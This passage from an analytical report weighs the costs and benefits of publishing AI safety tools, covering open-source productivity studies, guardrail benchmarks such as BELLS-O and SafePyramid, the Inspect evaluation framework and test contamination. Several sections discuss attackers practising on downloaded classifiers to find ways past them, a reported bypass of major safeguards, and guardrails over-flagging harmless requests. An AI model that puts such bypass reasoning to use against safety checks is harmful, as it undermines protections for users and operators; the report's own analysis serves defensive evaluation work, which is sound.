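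Emery and colleagues acknowledge that companies may publish closely tied projects to gain extra sales, even if such projects are worth less on average. Their result is evidence against a simple rule that releasing a free tool earns more the closer the tool is to a paid product. It doesn't show whether a widely useful guardrail can increase sales of chips or computing time.

### What users gain from free software

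Whether a release helps rivals depends partly on how much companies gain from using software that others have published. Frank Nagle, then at the University of Southern California, studied this with data on American companies from 2000 to 2009. An early draft, *Crowdsourced Digital Goods and Firm Productivity* (2016), looked at free operating systems such as Linux and tested whether companies with more free software produced more than their spending on staff, equipment and technology would predict.

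Nagle found that a 1% increase in the use of free operating systems was associated with a 0.093% increase in productivity, worth about $2.2 million a year to the average company in the sample. The effect was larger for small companies and took more than a year to appear in full. He used several methods to account for the possibility that better companies simply adopt more free software. Survey data for some of the companies also showed no relationship between the quality of their management and how much free software they used.

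In the published version, *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity* (2019), Nagle found gains only for companies that already had what he calls an ecosystem of complementary capabilities. In *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, he gives technical staff and existing computer systems as examples of what a company needs. Companies that produced information technology or used it heavily benefited at once. Others saw no gain in the first year and only small ones later.

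If the same is true of guardrails, a free guardrail would be most useful to companies with engineers who can adapt and test it. A small bank with two programmers might get much less out of the same code than a competing AI laboratory would. That would be a problem for a laboratory that hopes its release will help customers more than rivals, because its rivals are among the companies best equipped to use the tool.

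A company can run nearly all its work on Linux, so small improvements add up across the whole business, whereas a guardrail affects only the company's AI products. This difference could weaken the comparison between the two. A good guardrail may also be valuable mainly because it prevents accidents, a benefit that productivity figures would largely miss.

### What contributors gain that free riders do not

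Nagle's other study, *Learning by Contributing* (2018), comes closest to measuring an advantage over rivals. He argued that companies pay employees to improve software that competitors can use for free because the employees learn from it. When a programmer submits a change to a large project, more experienced outsiders criticise it, and the programmer's employer gets better at using the software. Companies that use the same code without contributing to it don't learn from this feedback.

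Nagle combined data on technology use at some of the companies in his other study with the Linux Foundation's records of who had contributed code to Linux. Contributors might have been better companies to begin with, so he compared each one with non-contributors that had similar recorded characteristics (matching) and followed the same companies over several years (panel methods). He found that contributors got up to 100% more productive value from using open-source software than companies that used it without contributing.

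The 100% refers to the extra gain from using free software, not to a contributor's overall productivity. As a rough illustration, suppose a free rider gains $2.2 million from a 1% increase in its use of free software, the average figure from Nagle's 2016 draft. A contributor that got 100% more from the same increase would gain $4.4 million. The extra $2.2 million is worth having but small for a company that produces more than $2 billion a year in value.

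The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. When Nagle presented *Learning By Contributing* at a conference in August 2016, he put the difference at 11%, not 100%. That would cut the contributor's extra gain in the illustration from $2.2 million to about $240,000. Neither abstract explains the change. The words "up to" suggest that the published figure is the highest of several estimates, while the 11% may be an average. Nagle may also have revised his data or methods in the two years between the conference and publication.

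Matching can account only for recorded differences between companies. A company with unusually curious engineers might both contribute to Linux and make better use of it. If the data contain no measure of curiosity, researchers who use matching will attribute to the contributions some of what the engineers would have achieved anyway.

The result also applies better to joining a project than to starting one. Linux already had many experts when these companies contributed, so their employees had people to learn from. A company that publishes its own guardrail usually knows more about it than anyone else. The maker of a tool also approves a good deal of code written by others. According to Nagle's article in MIT Sloan Management Review, the benefits came mainly from writing code, not from approving it, probably because the people who approve changes are already experts.

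For safety tools, Nagle's work better supports the idea that a company benefits from having its engineers improve Inspect or NeMo Guardrails than the idea that the publishers of those tools benefit from releasing them. The security firms that updated their connectors to NeMo Guardrails may have learned something about the toolkit that their competitors did not. But a connector is a small addition at the edge of a project, and its author may get less expert criticism than someone who changes the core.

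### Which makers the studies leave out

Unlike the companies in these studies, most makers of AI safety tools had no publicly traded shares when they released them. This was true of OpenAI when it released Evals and gpt-oss-safeguard, and of Anthropic when it released Petri. The British government and the nonprofits have no shares. Some makers, such as NVIDIA and Meta, are publicly traded, but Emery and colleagues give no separate estimate for safety software. They report that AI projects had the highest average value of any topic. That may partly reflect who published them, because the formula multiplies by market value and many of the AI projects came from large companies whose market values were rising.

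Even for NVIDIA, three days of share prices would be little evidence of how investors valued a guardrail toolkit, because news about chip orders or export rules can easily move the shares by several percent in that time. Releases also often coincide with bigger announcements. OpenAI published Evals, its test software, on the same day as GPT-4, so even if its shares had been trading, investors' reaction to Evals would have been indistinguishable from their reaction to the model.

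Companies that publish software are also stronger than average to begin with. In 2023, 18% of American listed companies had projects on GitHub, but they made up 68% of the stock market's value and 80% of research spending. When Emery and colleagues compared companies within the same industry, those that published software were larger and held more patents. When they compared each company with itself before and after its first project, nearly all of these differences disappeared. One would expect this if strong companies were more likely to publish software, rather than if publishing made companies strong.

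The same problem affects their most encouraging result. Companies whose projects had twice the estimated value had sales growth 0.8 percentage points higher over the next three years, and profit growth 0.7 points higher. But the study compared different companies in the same industry, so it did not control for lasting differences between them, such as better management. *Discussion* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides on the paper, makes this point in the heading "Correlational not Causal".

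Changelog's *Learn by contributing* notes that the contributors Nagle studied were also large organisations, and that he planned to study smaller ones later. A large company can spare an engineer to work on Linux for a year, but a startup with six engineers would be giving up a sixth of its technical staff, and the lessons would have to be much more valuable to justify that.

### Startups and AI models

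Research on startups covers companies more like the makers of LLM Guard and Guardrails AI. *Open Source Innovation by Software Startup Firms* (2025) examines why more and more startups give away inventions they could have kept exclusive. It proposes that openness can help them earn money by giving them access to outside resources. Emery and colleagues also cite work by Conti, Peukert and Roche that links startups' activity on GitHub to their access to venture capital.

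A guardrail startup could lose sales by publishing its code but still benefit if the project's popularity attracted investors or a buyer. Guardrails AI and the company behind LLM Guard were both acquired. But funding doesn't guarantee profit or competitive advantage, since investors can back a company that never earns anything, and a rival with a popular free tool can raise money in the same way.

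The closest study to AI safety tools is about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other developers build products. According to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to the owner. The rest of the return comes later, as outside developers build on the model and the owner learns from their work, which leads to a better next model that more people adopt.

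A safety classifier could follow the same path. Users who run it on real conversations would find attacks it misses, and the maker could use their reports to train the next version. The maker benefits only if it can bear the early losses, see what users discover, and keep producing new versions. LLM Guard's owner stopped development, so what users learn from the final version will not improve a later one.

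The long-term gain is also harder to verify than the short-term cost. The study uses future benefits to explain why owners choose openness when the immediate returns are too low. If it assumes, as economic studies of this kind usually do, that owners chose in their own interest, it would treat an owner who opened a model out of conviction or by misjudgement as one who expected a large future profit. An owner could also recover all its costs over time without gaining an advantage over rivals, because they can read and build on the same outside work.

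## Publishing guardrails: what defenders and attackers get

A published guardrail's usefulness to customers, rivals and attackers depends first on how well it works. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a good example because it works differently from most earlier classifiers, OpenAI has stated the model's limits, and outside researchers have compared it with open and closed alternatives.

### From a written policy to a label

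OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The model takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a label along with its reasoning. A bank that lets its assistant explain investment funds but not recommend them would first write this rule down as a policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts: instructions for the answer, definitions of key terms, descriptions of what breaks the rule and what doesn't, and a few short borderline examples. The guide's sample policy on spam allows a welcome message to a new subscriber but treats a guarantee of 10,000 new followers overnight as spam.

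The bank's software then sends the model this policy and the assistant's draft reply, such as "Our technology fund is the best place for your savings." The model first writes out its reasoning about the policy, which engineers can read but customers don't see. It then gives its label in the form the policy specifies, such as a single digit, or the number of the broken rule with a sentence of explanation. The bank decides what to do next, for example block the draft or pass it to a member of staff.

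To build a traditional classifier, developers collect thousands of examples, label them under the policy, and train the model to separate one group from the other. The model never receives the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from the labeled examples. If the bank later decides that its assistant may recommend savings accounts but still not funds, it has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier, whereas with gpt-oss-safeguard it only has to edit a sentence in the policy.

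The newer approach still uses human judgments, but at an earlier stage. OpenAI began training Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind the release, by rewarding it for matching human experts' labels. Users of the published model benefit from this kind of training without labeling anything themselves.

### OpenAI's own results

In October 2025, OpenAI compared its two gpt-oss-safeguard models with Safety Reasoner and its general models. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the content correctly under all of them. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models and Safety Reasoner beat gpt-5-thinking, a much larger model that was then a flagship, and the gpt-oss models from which OpenAI had made gpt-oss-safeguard. On a moderation test set that OpenAI published in 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard scored slightly higher than all the other models, though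 its lead over Safety Reasoner was small enough to be due to chance. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, it scored slightly lower than both Safety Reasoner and gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI chose the tests and wrote their policies, so the results mainly show how the models perform on policies like its own. It also stated several limits. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks. Adding more policies to one request causes small but meaningful losses of accuracy. The guide suggests policies of about 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the model can handle about 10,000. Because the model writes out its reasoning, it is slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI deals with this by having small, fast classifiers pick out content that might matter and using the reasoning model only on that.

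### Comparisons with other guardrails

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including general models that they asked whether a message was harmful. None of the three works for a guardrail vendor. In one test, they gave 24 systems 1,100 clearly harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, and repeated nearly all the runs five times. Selected results follow.

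| System | Weights | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Open | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | Open | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| WildGuard | Open | 92.5% | 0.3% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (general model) | Closed | 92.1% | 0.9% | 1.42 |
| Lakera Guard | Closed | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | Closed | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
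| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Open | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Closed | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Open | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Open | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

The eight systems that caught the most harmful requests all had open weights, and less than three percentage points separated the first from the eighth. A company that published another general content filter of this quality would give its rivals little they couldn't already download. Open models differed from each other far more than the best open model differed from the best closed one. Some of that variation may be due to which kinds of harm each model's training covered.

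The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 89.0% of harmful requests. The model it is based on, gpt-oss-20b, caught 61.9% of the harmful requests on which it gave a verdict, so the extra training seems to have helped a good deal. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard also caught more than OpenAI's free moderation service did.

The test favours open models in one respect. Waibl and colleagues left out Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check messages to and from its own models, because Anthropic does not sell them separately. Other companies may have strong guardrails that they keep to themselves. The test also excluded borderline requests, long conversations and real customer traffic. Every general model received the same short instruction, although a longer one raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by ten percentage points in a trial.

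The ranking changed when requests were disguised as jailbreaks. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful requests, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless ones in similar disguises. Every other specialised jailbreak detector flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones. General models were better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The closed GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the harmful requests, slightly more than the open gpt-oss-120b, which caught 88.2%.

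Custom policies are a harder test, and OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to handle them. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for 1,000 conversations and asked models to list every rule each conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 separate rules. The next level had about 29, including exceptions and conditions, and the hardest had about 33, written in invented terms so that models could not rely on what they already knew. The table gives the share of conversations for which a model's list was exactly right.

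| Model and method | Separate rules | Rules with exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

When the policy had exceptions, the open model was almost never right until the researchers gave it one rule at a time, together with the parts of the policy that affected that rule. It was then right in 42% of cases. It applied single rules fairly well but could not combine many of them. A bank could split its policy in the same way, but checking each rule separately would take more time and computing power. If each check took about half a second, as it did for the smaller model in *BELLS-O*, 29 checks in a row would take about 15 seconds. Running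 them in parallel would save time but not computing power.

The absolute scores call for some caution because three AI models decided the correct answers by majority vote, and human experts reviewed only a sample, agreeing with more than 90% of it. If 2% of the rule labels were wrong, a perfect guardrail would match all 29 labels in only about 56% of cases. But such errors affect every model and are unlikely to explain why one scored 35% and another 2%.

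Smaller models are also approaching the performance of larger ones. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes an open 3-billion-parameter classifier from the French company Mistral that follows a written policy and answers in a single token. On Mistral's own test of new policies, its F1 score, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms, was 91.3%, against 94.1% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists several new products that promise fast, cheap classification, including closed services such as OpenAI's Decisions API. Mistral's model appeared nine months after gpt-oss-safeguard. If a competitor can publish a much smaller tool of nearly the same quality in that time, a company gains little lasting advantage from keeping a general policy-following classifier secret.

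### What defenders gain

The fullest statement of the case for release comes from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. In their report, François and colleagues conclude that openness can make AI safer by allowing independent scrutiny, letting people fix problems locally and involving more cultures in deciding what is safe. The organisers had already taken a side when Mozilla and Columbia University, which funded the meeting, coordinated an open letter a year earlier that called openness "an antidote not a poison". The report is a considered argument by people who know the tools, but its conclusions need support from tests such as those above.

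One argument for publishing a guardrail is that outsiders can inspect it. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, points out that guardrails used to be proprietary classifiers that users noticed only when their requests were refused without explanation. Outsiders can still learn a lot about a closed product by using it, as Waibl and colleagues did when they uncovered Lakera Guard's false alarms without its weights. But a researcher who has the weights can run exactly the same version again next year and see the probability behind each verdict. Researchers need these probabilities to work out how accuracy changes as a filter becomes stricter, and some closed services withhold them. Users who have the weights also don't have to worry that a vendor will suddenly change the model.

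Privacy is the strongest part of the case for release, since anyone with the weights can check messages without sending them to a vendor. The cost depends on how busy the user's machines are. Waibl and colleagues put the computing cost of Qwen3Guard at about $129 per million requests when it handled them one by one, and about $4 when it handled many together. A large bank has enough traffic to reach the lower figure, but a small firm may pay for a machine that sits idle most of the day.

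Users can also adapt an open guardrail to their own rules. Eisele (2026), in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, gives an example in which one copy of Mistral's classifier serves both a public help desk and a security research lab. The lab's policy can allow requests for simulated attacks that the help desk's policy would block. The model can run on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. A closed service could also offer custom policies, so this benefit depends partly on the tool's design. But only open weights let users retrain the model when rewriting the policy isn't enough.

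### Languages and compatibility

Adapting a guardrail to another language is harder than translating its policy. François and colleagues found too few tests for languages other than English and for images and sound. Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani of Mozilla.ai, a company set up by the Mozilla Foundation, addressed the language gap in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. They wrote 30 questions, in English and Farsi, that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, and collected answers from three language models. Three guardrails then checked each answer against the same policy in English and in Farsi. Because the two versions meant the same thing, the verdicts should not have changed.

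Scores from a guardrail called Glider changed often, moving by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4 in 37% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer. A guardrail based on OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, which gives only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. A third, FlowJudge, was steadier, with at most 3.3% of its scores moving by two points or more. But it gave higher marks than the human reviewer, especially for answers in Farsi, so it may have been consistent mainly because it was lenient.

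The explanations were unreliable as well. Glider criticised one answer for misusing names that did not appear in it, and in another case assumed the user was Syrian when nobody had mentioned a nationality. Readable reasoning is a selling point of this kind of guardrail, but an auditor who relied on it here would have been misled. The sample was small, one person provided the human scores, and the researchers ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of the changes could be random. Even so, a humanitarian organisation would be unwise to use a guardrail whose verdict may depend on the language its rules are written in.

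Openness made this study easier to carry out and lets others work on the fault, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models in several languages, but only as chatbots, and warned that those results don't directly measure how well the models classify content. Anyone who wants to use one in Farsi still has to test how well it classifies Farsi content.

More tests now cover images and sound, but gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text. *Omni-UBench* (2026) scores guardrails on text, images and sound together. The best specialised guardrail scored 86.0 out of 100, behind two general models that scored 87.6 and 91.9.

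François and colleagues also emphasise that makers duplicate one another's tools and that many of the tools don't work together. These problems are worst for developers who use open models, because closed models often come with built-in filters. Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* describes a free package that puts many guardrails behind one interface, so programmers can switch between them by changing a name in the code. Pakzad and Nissani used it for their study. The package makes guardrails much easier to compare, which matters because the available ones catch anywhere from 18% to 95% of harmful requests. It also makes them easier to replace, which is good for users but makes it harder for any one maker to keep its customers.

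### Protection for small firms

In a Fortune article published a week after the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, Vasilios Mavroudis, a principal research scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, said the model is probably useful to small companies that could not train one themselves (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's new safety tools*). Release spares them the expense of training, since OpenAI has already paid for the expert judgments and computing time, and companies of any size get the same weights.

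The firm still has to write a good policy, choose a model and test it. It may also have to set up a faster filter in front of the model, as OpenAI does. Nagle found that companies without technical skills gained little from free operating systems, which suggests that many small firms will get less from the weights than larger ones. A closed guardrail that needs no setup could protect them better, if they can afford it and are willing to share their data. Release helps small firms most when somebody else, such as a software supplier or a nonprofit, turns the model into a finished product for them.

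### What attackers gain

An attacker can download a published classifier as easily as a small firm can. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that release would make it easier to find ways around gpt-oss-safeguard and similar safeguards. A company that runs a hosted service has a record of attempts to probe it and can slow down or ban an account that sends too many suspicious messages, but nobody monitors what people do with their own copy.

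Practising on a released classifier helps an attacker most when the target uses the same one. The practice may be wasted against a different classifier, though Nolan reports that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones too. A release can therefore weaken the defences of companies that never adopted the tool, including rivals of its maker. No published measurement shows the size of this effect for gpt-oss-safeguard.

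Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks the loss from publishing guardrails is small because determined attackers succeed anyway. He told Nolan that his group had found a way past the major developers' safeguards that worked about 95% of the time. He thinks guardrails still help against less determined people, and that publishing them lets more developers stop those people.

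This argument is much stronger for some harms than for others. On a forum, stopping casual offenders removes most spam and abuse, and the few experts who get through do little extra damage. When a filter protects information about biological weapons, nearly all the danger comes from a handful of determined people, so even a modest advantage for them could outweigh better protection against everyone else. OpenAI reviews content about biology with Safety Reasoner, which it has not released.

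### Shared weaknesses and false security

When many companies use the same guardrail, a weakness in it exposes them all. Popular closed services have this problem too, but the vendor can fix the model once and protect every customer the same day. Each user of a downloaded model has to install the new version, and some never will. Copies of LLM Guard, which its owner has stopped maintaining, will keep whatever weaknesses they had.

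John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argued that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's tools, it would risk sharing their faults and entrenching one company's idea of safety. gpt-oss-safeguard partly addresses the second risk by letting users write their own policies. But no policy defines every word, and the model interprets undefined words using what it learned from OpenAI's training. Two companies might write quite different rules against "degrading" language and still get the same interpretation of "degrading".

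Free guardrails may leave buyers feeling safer than they are, an objection that gave Nolan's article its headline. The tests offer good reasons for concern. In *BELLS-O*, Meta's Llama Guard 4 missed 30% of plainly harmful requests and Google's ShieldGemma missed 82%, which would probably surprise a developer who had picked either one because of its maker. In the Mozilla.ai study, researchers asked how long a rejected asylum seeker in Milan had to appeal. Some answers gave about 15 days and others about 30. FlowJudge described an answer as fully compliant and factual, even though it could not look up the law.

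Search tools help a guardrail only if its model uses them. Pakzad reports on a session in which 35 people compared guardrails with and without web search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched every time, but GPT-5 Nano rarely did. The search tools changed the verdict in only about 10% of cases, although in one of these the guardrail detected a factual error that it had missed without search.

The risk of false security is a stronger argument against using an untested guardrail than against publishing one. Customers could also misjudge a closed product such as Lakera Guard, and researchers can examine open tools more closely. But publishing a free guardrail does add to the risk, because a company that doesn't have to justify the expense can add one to satisfy a manager or customer without asking what it catches. Makers can reduce the risk by publishing error rates for each language and kind of harm.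 OpenAI went some way towards this when it said that trained classifiers may do better than its own guardrail.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and learned classifiers

Defenders of publication often cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military communications in the nineteenth century. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) summarizes his view that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design except the key, the secret value that locks and unlocks a message. Engineers build modern encryption this way, publishing the method while each user keeps a key secret.

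The principle works because a key is easy to change and hard to guess. If a spy steals a key, the army can issue a new one and keep using the same machines. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker who knows the whole method and tries a trillion keys a second would still need far longer than the age of the universe to try them all.

A learned classifier has no such key. Anyone with its weights can predict every verdict it will give under a known policy. It also makes mistakes without any attack. Qwen3Guard, the best in the *BELLS-O* test, missed 5.1% of plainly harmful requests. If each attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker would succeed at least once about 15% of the time with three attempts and about 65% of the time with twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows why the number of tries matters. A live service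 can limit tries by suspending accounts, but it can't limit them on a private copy of the classifier.

Some parts of a published guardrail work somewhat like a cryptographic key, because the defender can keep them secret and change them easily. One is the written policy, which a gpt-oss-safeguard user can change in minutes. But an attacker can guess most of it, since nearly every policy bans roughly the same dangerous things, and a weakness may lie in how the model reads any policy. Another is the threshold, the score above which the system blocks a message. It is just as easy to change, but lowering it to catch more attacks also blocks more messages from honest customers.

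Retraining comes nearest to changing an encryption key, because it changes the weights themselves. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that its makers retrain whenever a new threat appears in live traffic. Its score on one kind of political misinformation rose from about 22 to 99 out of 100 within two updates. The makers included all the earlier data each time they retrained it, so it did not forget old threats. Open guardrails that nobody had updated did much worse on the same threats, but the comparison was uneven because only the retrained model had trained on them. The result is good evidence that retraining can quickly repair a known weakness, but little evidence about weaknesses nobody has found yet. A retrained classifier may also share many faults with the version before it, whereas a new encryption key makes the old one useless.

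Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a guardrail's secrecy than for publishing the guardrail. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* itself says that the principle does not require disclosing every detail, and it accepts secrecy as one protection among several. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) adds that hiding information about machine-learning systems has brought only limited security, because motivated attackers get around it. If so, a company that publishes its classifier gives up limited protection. It benefits only if outsiders report weaknesses and the company can fix them.

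Mavroudis told Nolan that sharing defences may cause some short-term pain but makes them hard to get around in the long run. This happened with encryption, where decades of public attacks weeded out the weak methods. Nobody has yet shown that it will happen with classifiers, since fixing one fault in a classifier doesn't prove that similar faults are gone.

### The comparison with open security tools

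The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers a more recent precedent. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons*, by CISA officials Cable and Black, compares open AI models with the free tools that security specialists use to test networks and that criminals can also use. In a passage that François and colleagues quote, Cable and Black wrote that the security community generally thinks the benefits of such tools to defenders outweigh the harm. Adversaries will often get the tools whether or not anyone publishes them.

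The comparison holds well for a guardrail's ordinary code, such as the part that receives messages and passes them to a classifier. Programmers can find a flaw there, fix it and check that the fix works. CISA's more recent advice to government agencies applies directly to this code. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that agencies should track the open-source components they use, install security fixes as soon as practical, be ready to contribute fixes of their own, and replace projects that lose support.

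This holds less well for the classifier's weights. A security fix for a classifier is a new set of weights, and a bank that has retrained the old set on its own data must repeat that work and test the result again. Attackers can also use a tool for breaking into networks against anyone, while a copy of a classifier is mainly useful against the companies that run it or something similar.

Cable and Black's point that adversaries will get the tools anyway also applies to some tools more than others. Attackers can already study dozens of general content filters, so another one adds little to what they know. But they cannot get the weights of an AI laboratory's private classifier for biological weapons unless someone steals them, so publishing those weights would give attackers something new.

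### Publishing some parts and keeping others

A company can publish the framework that connects the checks and keep the classifier it uses private. Outsiders can then find faults in the code, and other companies can plug in their own classifiers, as users of NeMo Guardrails already do. A rival doesn't have to build the framework but still has to build or buy good detection. This suits a company whose advantage is its data, but it does little for small firms that need a working classifier.

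OpenAI has gone further by releasing models related to its private classifier, Safety Reasoner. The released models did about as well as Safety Reasoner on two of OpenAI's three tests and only slightly worse on the other, so users get most of its ability to apply a policy. But what an attacker learns from the public models may also work on the private one. Mavroudis thinks OpenAI probably considers this a low risk, since it has other safeguards and employs people who continually test them. For example, an attacker would also have to get past its small first-stage classifiers, which are separate models.

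As a middle course, users can download open weights and retrain them privately, so that an attacker has the original but not the version in use. The protection is hard to measure because the two versions may still share weaknesses, and users have to keep up the retraining. But companies that do this will have somewhat different defences, which reduces the danger that one attack will work on all of them.

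A maker can also give access only to people who apply for it. Waibl and colleagues did this with their test data, which include harmful answers from AI models. Restricting a classifier this way would let academics look for weaknesses while making casual misuse harder. But it would also turn away some of the small firms that release should help, and a single leak would end the restriction.

Anthropic releases less. It has published how it makes its constitutional classifiers from a set of written principles, but it runs the classifiers only around its own models. This lets competitors copy the method without letting attackers download the weights. However, outside researchers can't easily compare these classifiers with alternatives, and customers who want to know whether they are better than a free one have to rely largely on Anthropic's own figures.

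## Publishing evaluations: shared software and exposed test questions

A published evaluation framework usually becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because they can exchange tests, fix faults in the same software and compare results. Publishing the test questions, however, can make them less useful, because a developer that trains a model on them, even by accident, raises the model's score without improving the skill they are supposed to measure.

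### One small test in Inspect

Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), builds each test from separate parts. Its documentation demonstrates these parts on a version of the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether a person can work out that someone else holds a false belief.

The dataset is a table of questions and target answers. In one row, Hannah and Noah enter a patio where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The target is "pantry", because Hannah moved it herself. A model that had only learned that people in such stories look in the old place would answer "bucket".

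Solvers are the steps that produce an answer. This test uses three. The first tells the model to reason step by step, the second sends it the question and collects the reply, and the third has the model criticise its own answer. A scorer then compares the result with the target. The model might write "She'll go to the pantry, since she put it there", which doesn't match the target word for word, so the scorer uses a model to judge whether the two agree. Inspect records all this in a log that a researcher can read question by question.

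A test about sweaters needs only text, but a test that asks an agent to repair a program requires the agent to run code. Inspect can confine that code to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that protects the researcher's machine. Researchers can also cut the sandbox off from the internet.

Because the parts are separate, a bank could replace the questions about sweaters with questions about overdrafts and keep the solvers and the scorer. It could also test another company's model by changing one name in the command.

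### Why Apollo Research and METR switched

Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI agents for dangerous behaviour, had spent a year developing its own framework and had run tens of thousands of test samples through it before switching to Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the drawbacks it considered. Apollo would have less control over the design. It had prioritised type safety, a discipline that catches some programming mistakes early, in its own code, but Inspect's developers had not. A framework for everyone would also be more complex than one that did only what Apollo needed. New features might take longer because outside maintainers could have other priorities, and moving the existing tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs.

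The trial eased Apollo's worry about speed, because Inspect's developers often answered complicated questions within minutes or hours and had many of the features it requested working by the next morning. Apollo also expected them to build things that would have taken Apollo months, such as secure sandboxes for agents. Another reason to switch was that Apollo had found it painful to rewrite its tests for a partner's framework in earlier joint projects.

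Apollo Research published this account when it switched, so it expected the move to be worth the effort but had not measured any saving. A heavy user still deciding whether to adopt a tool may also get quicker answers than later users.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, made the same choice. On the page for its own tool, *Vivaria*, METR advises new projects to consider Inspect and says it is winding down work on new Vivaria features. Migration takes care because, as METR's comparison shows, the two tools use "task" differently. METR called a single problem a "task" and a group of problems a "task family", while Inspect calls them a "sample" and a "task". METR still writes its own software, but now builds it on top of Inspect. Its *Hawk* tool, for example, runs large numbers of Inspect evaluations on cloud computers.

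### Who gains from a common framework

In June 2026, AISI published more of the machinery around Inspect, which most evaluation teams had been building from scratch. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides it into five layers:

- **Evaluate:** Inspect itself.
- **Isolate:** sandboxes whose strength matches the danger of the test.
- **Connect:** a gateway that records and limits researchers' use of commercial models.
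- **Run:** the machines, data and computing power that researchers work with.
- **Scale:** supercomputers for running the largest open-weight models.

AISI said that more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect and that its companion collection, Inspect Evals, held more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Neither figure shows how many organisations rely on the framework. Apollo's and METR's decisions to switch to Inspect are better evidence of its value, because each spent time switching and gave up a tool it had built.

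When ten organisations use ten different frameworks, sharing a test among all of them means rewriting it nine times. If they all use Inspect, they can run one another's tests without rewriting them, and an eleventh organisation that joins can immediately run theirs and offer its own. Each user gets more from the product as the number of users grows, which economists call a network effect. Apollo used the same argument to encourage others to adopt Inspect, and it had an interest in persuading them because it benefits whenever another organisation joins.

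A new evaluator with few engineers probably gains most, because the shared software gives it more than Apollo built in a year. A large AI laboratory can afford its own framework and saves less, though sharing one makes it easier to run outsiders' tests before releasing a model. Companies that sell similar software lose a selling point. AISI sells nothing and has no commercial rivals, so it can benefit from other people's tests and fixes without worrying about who else benefits.

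Evaluators such as Apollo and METR could give up their own frameworks because their value evidently lies in knowing what to test and how to interpret the results. An AI company that published a framework would share most of the benefit with its rivals. An error in one of Inspect's scorers could affect many organisations at once, as could an error in a widely used guardrail.

### How leaked questions change a ranking

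Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which distorts its score. If *t* is the model's true score, *f* the share of questions that leaked and *m* its score on the leaked ones, then:

reported score = (1 − *f*) × *t* + *f* × *m*

Suppose a model would score 60% on questions it had never seen, but 20% of the test questions leaked and it gets 95% of those right. It earns 48 points from the clean questions (0.8 × 60) and 19 from the leaked ones (0.2 × 95), for a reported score of 67%. A rival that has seen none of the questions scores 64%, so it ranks three points behind even though it is four points better on unseen questions. Any leak above about 11.4% of the questions would reverse the order.

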